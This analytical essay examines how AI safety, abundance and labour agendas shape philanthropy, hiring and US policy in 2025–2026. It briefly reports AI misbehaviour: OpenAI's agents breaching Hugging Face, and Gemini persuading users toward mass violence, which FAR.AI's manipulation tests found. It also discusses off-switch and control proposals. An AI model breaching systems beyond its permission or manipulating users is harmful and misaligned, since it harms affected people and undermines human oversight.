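A staff shortage may explain Coefficient Giving's large grants. But the funder also wants its strongest grantees to buy more computing and pay higher salaries, and it might have made the same grants for that reason even with a full staff.

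Other funders distribute money with few permanent staff. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round used twelve part-time evaluators to recommend $63 million, or about $5 million per evaluator. Coefficient Giving could also bring in part-time evaluators, including one or two labour economists.

The comparison is a little unfair because those evaluators choose among existing applications, while Coefficient Giving's staff also try to identify missing organisations and persuade someone to start them, which takes much longer. This is a good reason to want permanent staff for creating new organisations, but a weaker reason to leave an established group short of money, since a part-time evaluator could assess its request.

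Hiring has been uneven too. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was "hiring aggressively", but Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page on 15 October, though it may have been between hiring rounds. The OpenAI Foundation has advertised more than 20 roles and describes its team as "still small". Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so foundations often hire them from one another.

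### Two people who changed jobs

Caleb Watney's appointment at Coefficient Giving is the best evidence that the abundance and AI safety agendas share staff as well as ideas. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says he co-founded the Institute for Progress and was its co-CEO, managing work on AI, skilled immigration and how science is organised. Before that he worked at the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and the free-market R Street Institute.

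Luke Muehlhauser ran the American AI policy grants until Watney took charge of them along with the Abundance and Growth Fund. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and has renamed his own team to emphasise international policy. Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually take over all the American work. It has put someone who became known for promoting faster progress in charge of a large part of its AI safety programme.

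Coefficient Giving hired from a group it already knew and funded. It was an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, and Matt Clancy, who runs the Abundance and Growth Fund, had worked there with Watney. The appointment therefore doesn't show that the two agendas were far apart beforehand. It also doesn't show that the foundation's grants will change, since the two budgets are still separate and Muehlhauser's team may continue to make some American grants. A shift in AI policy grants towards, say, hiring engineers into government would be better evidence that the agendas are mixing.

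Michael Belinsky's move is weaker evidence of how agendas affect hiring. Manifund reports that he led the AI safety science programme at Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Both foundations fund technical safety research, so he could do much the same work at either. Manifund doesn't give his new role, and he isn't among the three people it lists as publicly named members of the AI resilience team.

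His earlier career is more unusual for the field. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky*, he co-founded a social enterprise that designs impact bonds, in which investors pay for a social programme and get their money back if it meets agreed targets. He led the team that designed India's first impact bond, for girls' education. That experience would be useful for testing job training or income support, but there is no sign yet that the OpenAI Foundation hired him for that work.

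His departure may have delayed grants at Schmidt Sciences. The foundation had closed three calls for AI safety research by August and was due to announce decisions on two of them in the summer. By 1 November it had announced no winners from any of the three and had not named his successor. The delay could have other causes, but a foundation that loses a programme head during a grant round will often take longer to finish it.

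Jacob Trefethen also stayed in his field when he moved from Coefficient Giving, where he directed more than $500 million in science and health grants, to the OpenAI Foundation, where he now runs the programme on curing diseases. Inside Philanthropy notes that he used to describe his work in the language of effective altruism. Neither job was about AI safety, but he may have brought that movement's way of comparing grants to the foundation.

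### Paying people to change careers

Funders can also increase the supply of workers directly. BlueDot Impact, which describes its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity", pays people to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. Its *Career Transition Grants* lists $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. On 1 November, Manifund recorded 95 grants worth $5.65 million. The total may have fallen because BlueDot has since moved some grants into other categories.

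BlueDot launched these grants only in May 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* reports $6.7 million in similar grants from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, handed that programme to BlueDot in September 2026.

The old programme could pay for long training. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* describes Alexandra Souly, a former Microsoft software engineer who took a BlueDot course, received a grant for a master's degree in machine learning, and now tests advanced models for signs of misalignment at the UK AI Security Institute. Another recipient, Cecil Abungu, moved from constitutional law to AI governance and then received a second grant for a doctorate. Coefficient Giving chose these examples, so they show the programme's best results rather than its usual ones.

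BlueDot generally doesn't pay for a master's or doctorate, because it thinks most people have a more direct route into the work. This policy fits the view that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, before a new doctoral student would graduate. It suits engineers who already have the skills better than aspiring labour economists, who usually need a doctorate.

Applicants for a career grant also have to explain how their success could reduce catastrophic risks from AI or biology. Someone who wanted funding for six months to learn how to run wage insurance trials would have to make the same argument about loss of control that the economists considered for Project Tailwind.

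BlueDot Impact's smaller awards reach far more people. *Rapid Grants* lists $4.3 million across 1,362 grants of up to $20,000. People who have taken a BlueDot course or are active in the AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to receive one. Past involvement is a quick way to judge commitment when decisions take five days, but relying on it also favours people who already accept the field's view of the main problem.

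### What job adverts can show

Job adverts give a wider picture of the skills employers want. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyses AI safety and security adverts that appeared between March 2023 and March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with roots in effective altruism. The board tags each advert with its main skills. An advert can have several tags, so the rows below overlap.

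| Kind of role | Closest tags | Adverts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Software engineering or information security | 1,210 | 33% |
| Research of any kind | Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Organising | Outreach, which may include communications | 253 | 7% |
| Economics | None | Unknown | Unknown |

The technical figure includes the 758 adverts tagged software and the 683 tagged security, counting the 231 with both tags only once. It leaves out adverts for alignment researchers that were tagged only for research, so the true technical share is probably higher. The research and policy rows may include some economists, but the tags don't identify them.

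Demand for skills also varied by employer. Among AI companies' adverts, 49 percent were tagged for information security and only 14 percent for policy, while 55 percent of public institutions' adverts were tagged for policy. Nonprofits accounted for much of the outreach work. Of 349 leadership roles across all employers, 34 percent were tagged for policy and less than 9 percent for research. The people who set priorities may therefore have different skills from most of the people they employ.

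These counts can't be used to rank the four agendas by demand for staff. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* explains that the organisation tries to list only roles that could contribute to a career reducing the largest risks from AI. A union organising job that involves helping warehouse workers bargain over automated surveillance would probably never be listed. A fair comparison would need separate counts for Humanity AI's grantees, AI companies' economics teams and abundance think tanks, using the same tags and dates.

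The board became more selective after the sample ended. In July, 80,000 Hours stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026). The board's manager had concluded that experienced people would do much more good working on transformative AI. 80,000 Hours kept junior jobs in those areas partly because it hopes people will learn skills there and later move to AI.

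80,000 Hours argues that most people can change cause without changing the kind of work they do, since every cause needs operations and communications staff. This is more true for an accountant than for a malaria researcher. The job board's latest change of focus may not redirect many people, because about 88 percent of its users since the previous change had already clicked only or mostly on AI-related roles.

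Many senior jobs never appear on a public job board. 80,000 Hours runs its own searches for employers, and *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (2026) reports that about half the people hired through these searches were never in its database. Job adverts therefore probably undercount the managers and grantmakers with the most influence over funding.

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) used employers' own hiring systems to count vacancies at eight AI safety organisations. On 17 June 2026, it found 69 roles. About 46 percent had explicitly senior titles, and only 6 percent, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people, so its courses and grants may produce applicants much faster than these employers can hire them, unless many of those people are already experienced or start their own organisations.

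## What each agenda asks of government

Foundations can pay for research and staff, but only governments can ban a type of AI, tax AI profits or extend unemployment benefits. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan and gave people a little over five weeks to reply. NITRD, the federal office for computing research that helped run the request, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates.

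### The 2025 submissions

The administration had already decided that the plan should "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome rules from hampering private companies. Groups that feared AI therefore had to persuade officials who mainly wanted to expand it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) presented a moratorium on uncontrollable AI as a way to protect the presidency from losing power. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, urged Trump's dealmakers to negotiate an international agreement on AI risk, "the biggest deal in human history". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* argued that the institute's proposals would improve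 AI governance whatever the reader thought about extinction. The submissions are evidence of both what each group wanted and what that group thought this government might accept.

Groups keen to build had an easier job. Chilson and Smith (2025) wrote *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* for the Abundance Institute. The Institute for Progress (2025) sent 14 pages on data centres, research, visas and export controls. *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarised the submission from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded.

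The AI Now Institute and its allies rejected the government's AI Action Plan altogether, and in July 2025 a coalition of more than 90 groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to oppose it. The table compares the People's plan with all the submissions above except MIRI's. A dash means that a group's main recommendations included no demand of that kind.

| Group | Limits on development | Testing and disclosure | Public research money | Permitting and energy | Labour and tax | State law |
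|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Beek, Future of Life Institute | Moratorium on AI that could escape control; off-switches | Incident reports; whistleblower programme | – | Privileged grid access only for companies with verified security | Federal tracking of job losses, and a plan to reduce them | – |
| ControlAI | Bans on superintelligence and on AI that improves AI; licences | Risk plans before training | – | – | – | – |
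| AI Now Institute and allies | Some AI never used at all | Accountability, without specific measures | – | Clean, affordable energy, without specific measures | Stable jobs, without specific measures | Against federal override |
| Institute for Progress | Export controls only | Government tests for national security risks | Large projects on reliability and security | Fast permits in return for security | – | – |
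| Chilson and Smith, Abundance Institute | None; less liability for developers | Testing institute limited to standards | Federal data for training AI | Faster permits and grid connections; easier nuclear licensing | – | Override by several routes |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, Andreessen Horowitz | None; punish harmful uses | Evaluation tools for startups | Public computing and data | – | Training | Federal lead; states police harmful conduct |

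A dash in the table is only weak evidence that a group gives a topic low priority. ControlAI wrote six pages about one danger, and officials may pay more attention to a short submission. Still, only the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now coalition treated job losses as something the government should prevent or reduce. No group in the table asked for a new tax.

The Institute for Progress built a database of recommendations from the 10,068 responses. It contains over 4,700, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025). The database is better for finding ideas than for measuring how common each demand was, because an AI system extracted and tagged the recommendations, and a company's detailed proposal counts the same as an individual's one-line suggestion.

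### Bans, licences and off-switches

ControlAI wants a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations. A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would have to declare its purpose. The regulator would also prohibit superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems, even below those thresholds.

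The data-centre threshold is very low compared with the training threshold. A data centre running at 10^17 operations per second would take 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to train a model large enough to need a licence. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed. A low threshold makes it harder to split a large training run between small sites, but it would also cover university clusters and startups that could never train a leading model alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues' complaint that some startups don't have a single lawyer on staff applies to this proposal.

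Van Beek asks for an off-switch in every advanced AI system. The switch would automatically stop a system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could restart it. The most capable systems would have a dead-man's switch, which stops a machine unless someone keeps confirming that it may run. The chips used for the most dangerous models would likewise shut down if their licence lapsed or they left an approved area.

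The Institute for Progress also wants chips that can report their location, to make smuggling harder. It estimates that smugglers could use about 60 shell companies to import 100,000 advanced chips through an exemption meant for small orders. But the institute opposes insecure "kill switches" because foreign customers might stop trusting American chips. An off-switch that an enemy could trigger would itself be dangerous, so Van Beek's proposal depends on whether engineers can make one that only authorized people can use.

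Andreessen Horowitz opposes regulating how developers build models. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that no law dictates how to build a computer, though it is illegal to use one to hurt somebody. That isn't quite true, since American regulators require computers to meet limits on radio interference before they go on sale. Dario Amodei prefers to compare AI with aircraft. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wants AI models to pass technical tests and audits before release.

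Much of the disagreement about limits on AI is over what to compare its harms to. Punishing misuse after the fact works well enough for fraud, because the victim can sue and the court can order repayment, but it doesn't work for an accident that kills everyone involved, because no one is left to sue, hear the case or pay.

Chilson and Smith would also weaken punishment, at least for developers, through a law limiting a developer's liability for harm that other people cause with its models. They argue that a developer can't foresee every use, and that the threat of lawsuits would make models overcautious and favour companies rich enough to defend themselves in court. This argument is reasonable for a forged video, where the forger is plainly to blame, but much weaker when the model has a defect that no customer could have found. A government that adopted both this proposal and Andreessen Horowitz's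 would have few ways to make developers look for such defects.

### Three plans for one testing institute

In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute was about a year old, and several groups had plans for it. ControlAI wanted to turn it into a powerful independent regulator outside the Department of Commerce, with commissioners from both parties and fees from the companies it licensed. The Institute for Progress wanted to keep it where it was, but have it test American and foreign models for national security risks and report directly to senior officials. Chilson and Smith wanted to rename it the AI Standards Institute, fold it back into its parent agency and keep it out of controversial policy decisions.

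The administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was close to the name Chilson and Smith had proposed. The centre kept testing models for cyberattack and weapons risks, as the Institute for Progress had asked. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing leading models' hacking abilities before release. According to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), developers would give agencies up to 30 days' early access. ControlAI's regulator, which would need an act of Congress, is still a proposal.

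The submissions may not have influenced the outcome, since an official who already wanted security testing would have made the same choice without reading them.

### Power in return for security

The Institute for Progress and the Future of Life Institute disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both would require AI companies to meet security requirements in return for easier access to electricity. The Institute for Progress wants "Special Compute Zones" where companies can quickly build data centres that use at least five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Those companies would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments. Van Beek's proposal for the Future of Life Institute would make privileged access to the grid conditional on similar protection.

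The Institute for Progress argues that AI companies neglect security because they are racing one another, and a company that spends heavily on it may fall behind. If every company in a zone has to meet the same standard, none falls behind the others by doing so. The same argument applies to safety testing, so a government could add tests to the bargain later.

Van Beek also wants stricter antitrust enforcement, partly because he thinks consolidation makes it more likely that AI will escape control. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticized the dominance of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple in its own response to the government, so this demand could unite people worried about safety with people worried about corporate power. But if racing causes companies to neglect security, adding competitors could make the neglect worse. Stronger antitrust enforcement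 is safer when combined with rules that every competitor has to follow.

Chilson and Smith ask for more electricity without the security conditions. They want grid operators to connect new power stations within a year, and they point out that Texas added 25 gigawatts between 2021 and 2023 while the next-highest grid added 15. They also want nuclear regulators to stop assuming that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, even at very small doses. They blame this assumption, and the rule that plants must keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, for much of the cost of nuclear power.

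Their main example exaggerates the rise in costs. It compares the Connecticut Yankee plant, which cost $1 billion in today's money and took five years to build, with the Vogtle project in Georgia, which cost over $30 billion and took 14. But Vogtle's figure covers two new reactors, which together produce nearly four times as much power as Connecticut Yankee did, so the cost per unit of power rose about eightfold rather than thirtyfold. That is still a very large increase, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the radiation rules.

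The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, has collected many similar demands from the abundance movement. Derek Thompson, for instance, hopes that AI's need for energy can be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform for clean energy". The project takes such statements as evidence that the movement serves technology companies. It's at least as likely that Thompson wanted permitting reform anyway and saw a powerful new ally. The collection also shows Inclusive Abundance joining Americans for Responsible Innovation in asking for more money for the government's AI standards agency, a demand that companies gain less from directly.

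Groups suspicious of regulation often support government spending. Andreessen Horowitz asks for a national institute to give startups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. The Institute for Progress wants an interpretability programme as ambitious as the Human Genome Project, possibly run through defence agencies. It also wants AI to help prove mathematically that software has no bugs. Engineers took five years to do this for one small operating-system kernel. The institute filed these requests four months before the Action Plan, which included the instruction on interpretability that led to AI Forge.

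### Jobs and the override of state law

Van Beek asked the Secretary of Labor to report on AI's effects on employment in every state and to identify the industries most at risk. The final Action Plan included a research hub on AI and the workforce but gave it no budget. Measuring job losses is cheap and offends few people, which helps explain why a group seeking a moratorium and a White House seeking dominance could both support it.

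The AI Now coalition wanted far more for workers but left the details to its members, probably so that nurses, climate campaigners and civil rights lawyers would all sign one document. As a result, the document does not specify which laws officials should draft. Unions have been more specific. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AFL-CIO asks for workers to have a say while companies develop AI systems, and for the right to bargain over how employers use them.

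State law divides the groups more sharply than jobs do. Chilson and Smith counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures by the end of February 2025 and proposed several ways to stop them. The president could make states with strict AI rules ineligible for some federal funds, speed up permits for projects in friendlier states, exempt federal contractors from state rules and support lawsuits. Congress could then override the state laws directly.

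Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that summer, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The administration continued the effort with an order in December 2025 pressing states to stop regulating AI on their own. In March 2026 it published a framework that asked Congress to overturn state rules and speed up permits for data centres. Union leaders said both proposals would harm workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

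A small company that has to follow 50 different laws faces a real burden, and a single federal standard would remove it. But overriding state laws without passing a federal standard would remove their protections too. A federal law that set strict rules and replaced the state ones could satisfy both a startup and a safety campaigner. Chilson and Smith want "light touch" national rules, so they would probably oppose a strict one.

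### Anthropic's tiers of unemployment

In June 2026 Anthropic published proposals on safety and on jobs together. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces them as "two sides of the same challenge". The safety proposals cover transparency, independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous releases. The jobs proposals set out what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment.

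| Level | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| At any level | Better data on AI and jobs; benefit systems that can expand quickly |
| About 5% | Wage insurance; training grants; easier occupational licensing; incentives to keep workers; wider access to investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits; help for particular industries; relief for basic needs; incentives to replace workers gradually |
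| Unprecedented | New taxes; possibly a basic income, a public wealth fund or shared ownership of companies |

Unemployment was 4.3 percent when the framework came out. In a labour force of roughly 170 million, about 1.2 million job losses would raise it to the first level, 5 percent, and an ordinary recession could cause that many. Anthropic regards high unemployment as the strongest warning if it comes with rapid economic growth, which would help distinguish the effects of AI from a recession. It also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income. Someone who gives up looking for work isn't counted as unemployed, so the rate could stay below 5 percent while many people left the workforce.

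The framework gives no number for the third level. American unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and about 25 percent in 1933. Taken literally, "unprecedented" would mean more than one worker in four was unemployed, and the framework doesn't make clear what the government should do at 15 or 20 percent. Congress would need a definite figure if it wanted the larger payments to start automatically.

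One proposal at the 10 percent level connects the two halves of Anthropic's programme. It would slow the spread of AI by giving firms a reason to replace workers gradually, and its purpose is to protect incomes rather than prevent a catastrophe. Someone who accepts Andreessen's argument about the harm done by delay should object to this proposal as much as to a safety rule.

Anthropic promised $150 million for a national fellowship programme in addition to its $200 million for economic research. Its competitors were considering similar measures. Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back".

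### Slowing down and stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools might let several countries slow down together and check that the others had done so. They would be useful even to someone who didn't yet want to slow down, because a government can't negotiate a limit that nobody can verify.

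In November, Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, third-party testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

In its June framework, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Blocking training would let the government act earlier, before there is a dangerous model that someone could steal or the company could use internally. Amodei's support for blocking training also brings him closer to ControlAI's proposed training licence, though he would let AI improve AI after a delay, while ControlAI would forbid it.

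A fixed wait would add proportionally more to development time as progress sped up. If a company took a year to build each new model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would add about 16 to 25 percent. If AI cut that year to three months, the same wait would add about 67 to 100 percent. It would slow companies most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei's critics in the existential-risk camp most want more time. They could reasonably doubt that 90 days is enough to understand a model built at that pace.

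David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would burden the leading company most, which would often be Anthropic.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their bill, which hasn't become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘Superintelligence’ Ban Would Criminalize Today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. This problem is inherent in banning precursors, because a trait that appears early enough to give warning is likely to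 appear in useful products too. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

Sanders's proposals also combine safety and distribution, which are usually treated separately. He has discussed a fund to share the wealth of AI companies with the public, while trying to ban those companies from building their most ambitious product. A voter who fears unemployment could support both, but the fund would be worth less if the ban passed.

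### From grants to campaigns

Demands like these depend on organisations that promote them and agencies that can carry them out. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen public testing of AI or defend the bodies that do it.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office |
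| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety bodies |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results |
| Total | $1,164,600 | |

Founders Pledge's fund paid about $965,000 of this, and Founders Pledge members gave the other $200,000. All of it went to nonprofits rather than to the agencies. FAR.AI's earlier tests suggest how much a small team can do. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence even when it refused a direct request for the same material. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance by more than 50 percentage points.

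The EU's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026 and needed outside help to use them. Whoever pays for that help has some influence over which dangers the office can measure. Founders Pledge paid for tests of manipulation. Nobody listed in its table is testing whether AI systems wrongly refuse people loans, though a regulator would need outside expertise for that too.

The grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is more openly political. Founders Pledge thinks that support for Britain's AI Security Institute has weakened in the current government and that defending it now will cost less than rebuilding it later. The money pays for opinion polls, press coverage and a common message among groups that favour AI safety.

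Public-accountability groups have their own funders. Humanity AI's first round of grants went to 12 organisations. Ten months before, six of them had joined the AI Now Institute's coalition against the Action Plan. The six are AI Now itself, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience and Digital Justice, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute and TechEquity. Private foundations in the United States can't earmark grants for lobbying, but a grant for research or general costs helps an organisation keep operating between campaigns.

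Companies can be more direct. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by Republican and Democratic strategists (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 17 times the total of Founders Pledge's five grants. The group's four priorities are transparency from leading AI companies, controls on chip exports, regulation of AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, and federal rules, with no override of state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards.

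None of the four is about jobs or incomes, even though Anthropic mentioned the labour market and job growth when it announced the gift. Four months later, it published a detailed plan for responding to unemployment and announced $200 million for research on the subject. So far, the company has put political money behind its safety demands but not its economic ones, which it has supported with research.

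Leading the Future, a political network on the other side, opposes state regulation of AI. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, at least five times Anthropic's gift. It operates mainly through a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action, a nonprofit, generally doesn't have to name its donors, and the $20 million gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

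### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Those issues are closer to the AI Now coalition's demands than to a ban on superintelligence.

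According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour safety did well. These results are weak evidence that voters chose regulation, because campaign groups pick their own races. A group that gives money to 20 candidates who were certain to win will have a perfect record and no influence on the results. In a landslide, any group that happened to back more of the winning party's candidates will also look successful.

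Contests in which party loyalty matters less are better evidence, such as a primary between two similar Democrats, one of whom supports AI regulation, or a local vote on a data centre. Transformer judged that AI did seem to decide some local races and ballot measures, but not votes more generally. A town that rejects a data centre may be worried about its water or its electricity bills, so even these results are weak evidence of whether people want independent testing of AI models.

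The elections changed who can pass a law. Transformer says strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but Trump can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

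## Whether the frame moves the money

Coefficient Giving's staff worry most about catastrophic risk, and they spend heavily on alignment research. Humanity AI's members worry that a few companies hold too much power, and most of their first pooled money went to groups that want the public to have more say. Each funder's grants match its view of the problem, but that match could have arisen without the view causing the grants.

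### Four explanations

A funder might decide what the main problem is and then look for grants that address it. If so, a change in its view of the problem would change its grants, even if its donors and the AI models in the news stayed the same.

Donors might also favour an account of the problem that suits the source of their wealth. Someone whose fortune depends on AI companies could sincerely prefer making AI safe over breaking up those companies, and hire grantmakers who agree. The grantmakers' views would then match their grants, but the donor's financial interest would explain both.

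Applicants can match a funder's agenda by changing only their wording. A researcher who studies why neural networks fail on unfamiliar data could call the work "reliability" for an engineering fund, "control" for a military one and "alignment" for Coefficient Giving. Grant records would then show three funders supporting work on three different problems, even though the researcher did the same experiments for each.

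Finally, events might change both how people talk about AI and what funders support, without either change causing the other. For example, a much better AI model can frighten funders and also make safety research more productive.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders act on their frame | A funder who adopts a new frame changes its grants, even with the same donors | The funder adopts a new frame and keeps paying for the same work |
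| Wealth selects the frame | Giving shifts when donors buy or sell AI shares | Donors with similar holdings back opposing agendas |
| Applicants relabel their work | Proposals change, but staff, methods and results don't | Grantees publish on subjects that are new to them |
| Events move both | Many funders change course soon after the same event | Funders respond to the same event by paying for different things |

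More than one of these can be true of a single grant, but an experiment could distinguish between some of them. A hundred grantmakers would score the same wage insurance trial. Half would read that it helps prevent a loss of human control, and the other half that it helps people who lose their jobs. A difference in scores would show that wording matters, and comparing scores across funds would show which wording works better at each fund. The closest thing to this experiment so far is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's use of three panels, which made very different choices from the same pool of applications, partly because of recusals and evaluators' personal priorities.

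### Same events, different grants

Coefficient Giving's frame is much older than its billion-dollar AI budget. Muehlhauser defined "transformative AI" for the organization in 2019, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the organization was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A frame that old can't explain why yearly commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Staff say commitments rose because transformative AI began to look closer, better models made experiments more useful, and new donors were on the way. Events and expected wealth therefore explain the size of the increase better than the frame does.

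Events alone don't explain where the money went. Within about a year, Britain launched the Alignment Project, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, and Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation promised $450 million between them for economic work. All these funders had seen the same AI models improve. If events alone determined grants, the funders should have chosen more similar projects.

Events can also create demand for work that a funder has already supported. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations. The Next Web reports that one was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI wanted help because of the breach, but Redwood was available to provide it partly because a funder had already taken the danger seriously.

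Sometimes a funder's official frame barely appears in its grants. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites an analysis of two decades of European Union research funding, which found that fewer than a third of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy, or ethics and responsibility. This is limited evidence that funders don't act on their frames, because the EU began presenting itself as the home of "trustworthy" AI only in the late 2010s, and many of the calls were older. Counting only the calls issued since then would be a fairer test.

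Britain's AI Security Institute provides a cleaner counterexample, since its alignment funding grew after it dropped "safety" from its name.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder's frame matters more if money can persuade researchers to change research topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money this takes for biomedical researchers.

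Scientists can propose their own subject to the NIH or answer a "request for applications", which names a topic and sets money aside for it. Myers scored how similar each request was to a scientist's earlier publications. His algorithm gave more weight to rare terms, so two documents that both discussed an unusual virus would score as more similar than two that both mentioned DNA. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on this similarity, the money available and the expected number of competitors.

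According to the abstract of an early draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those figures imply initial funding of about $333,000 a year, since quadrupling that amount adds $1 million.

One standard deviation is a small change. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, describes it as asking a vaccine researcher to switch to another virus while keeping the same laboratory animal and approach. In Myers's economics example, the starting paper is about drug companies' research, and even a less similar "next project" is still about that subject. Moving to interpretability would be a much bigger change for an economist who studies wages.

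Money had some effect on who responded to a funding request, but the similarity of their existing work to the request had a much larger effect. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A request therefore attracted mostly people who were already working on similar topics.

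This is also some evidence against the relabelling explanation. Myers measured distance by words, so if scientists could win grants by borrowing a request's vocabulary, they should have closed that distance easily. They didn't, perhaps because expert reviewers would have noticed. Relabelling may be easier in AI safety, where BlueDot decides on small grants within five days.

The estimate may be too high for an ordinary topic. NIH staff told Myers that they often used requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those areas for other reasons, the NIH had to pay extra to attract them. Congress may lower the estimate by asking for work on diseases that scientists already find promising. But NIH staff dilute such requests. After the Zika outbreak, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine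 in a broader call covering many pathogens.

Getting researchers to switch to AI safety could cost much less than getting biomedical researchers to change topics. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a virologist who changes topics may need several. A machine-learning engineer who moves from making models more capable to making them safer can keep the same computers and use most of the same skills.

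The field can also grow without persuading researchers to change subjects. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk have built an intellectual ecosystem separate from academia. Newcomers can start their careers there. Myers studied scientists who had already published, so his estimate doesn't apply to a 22-year-old choosing a first topic. A funder with a strong view of the problem can probably influence such people far more cheaply than it can influence established professors. The new institute for mathematicians is a riskier bet because it depends on attracting people who already have a subject.

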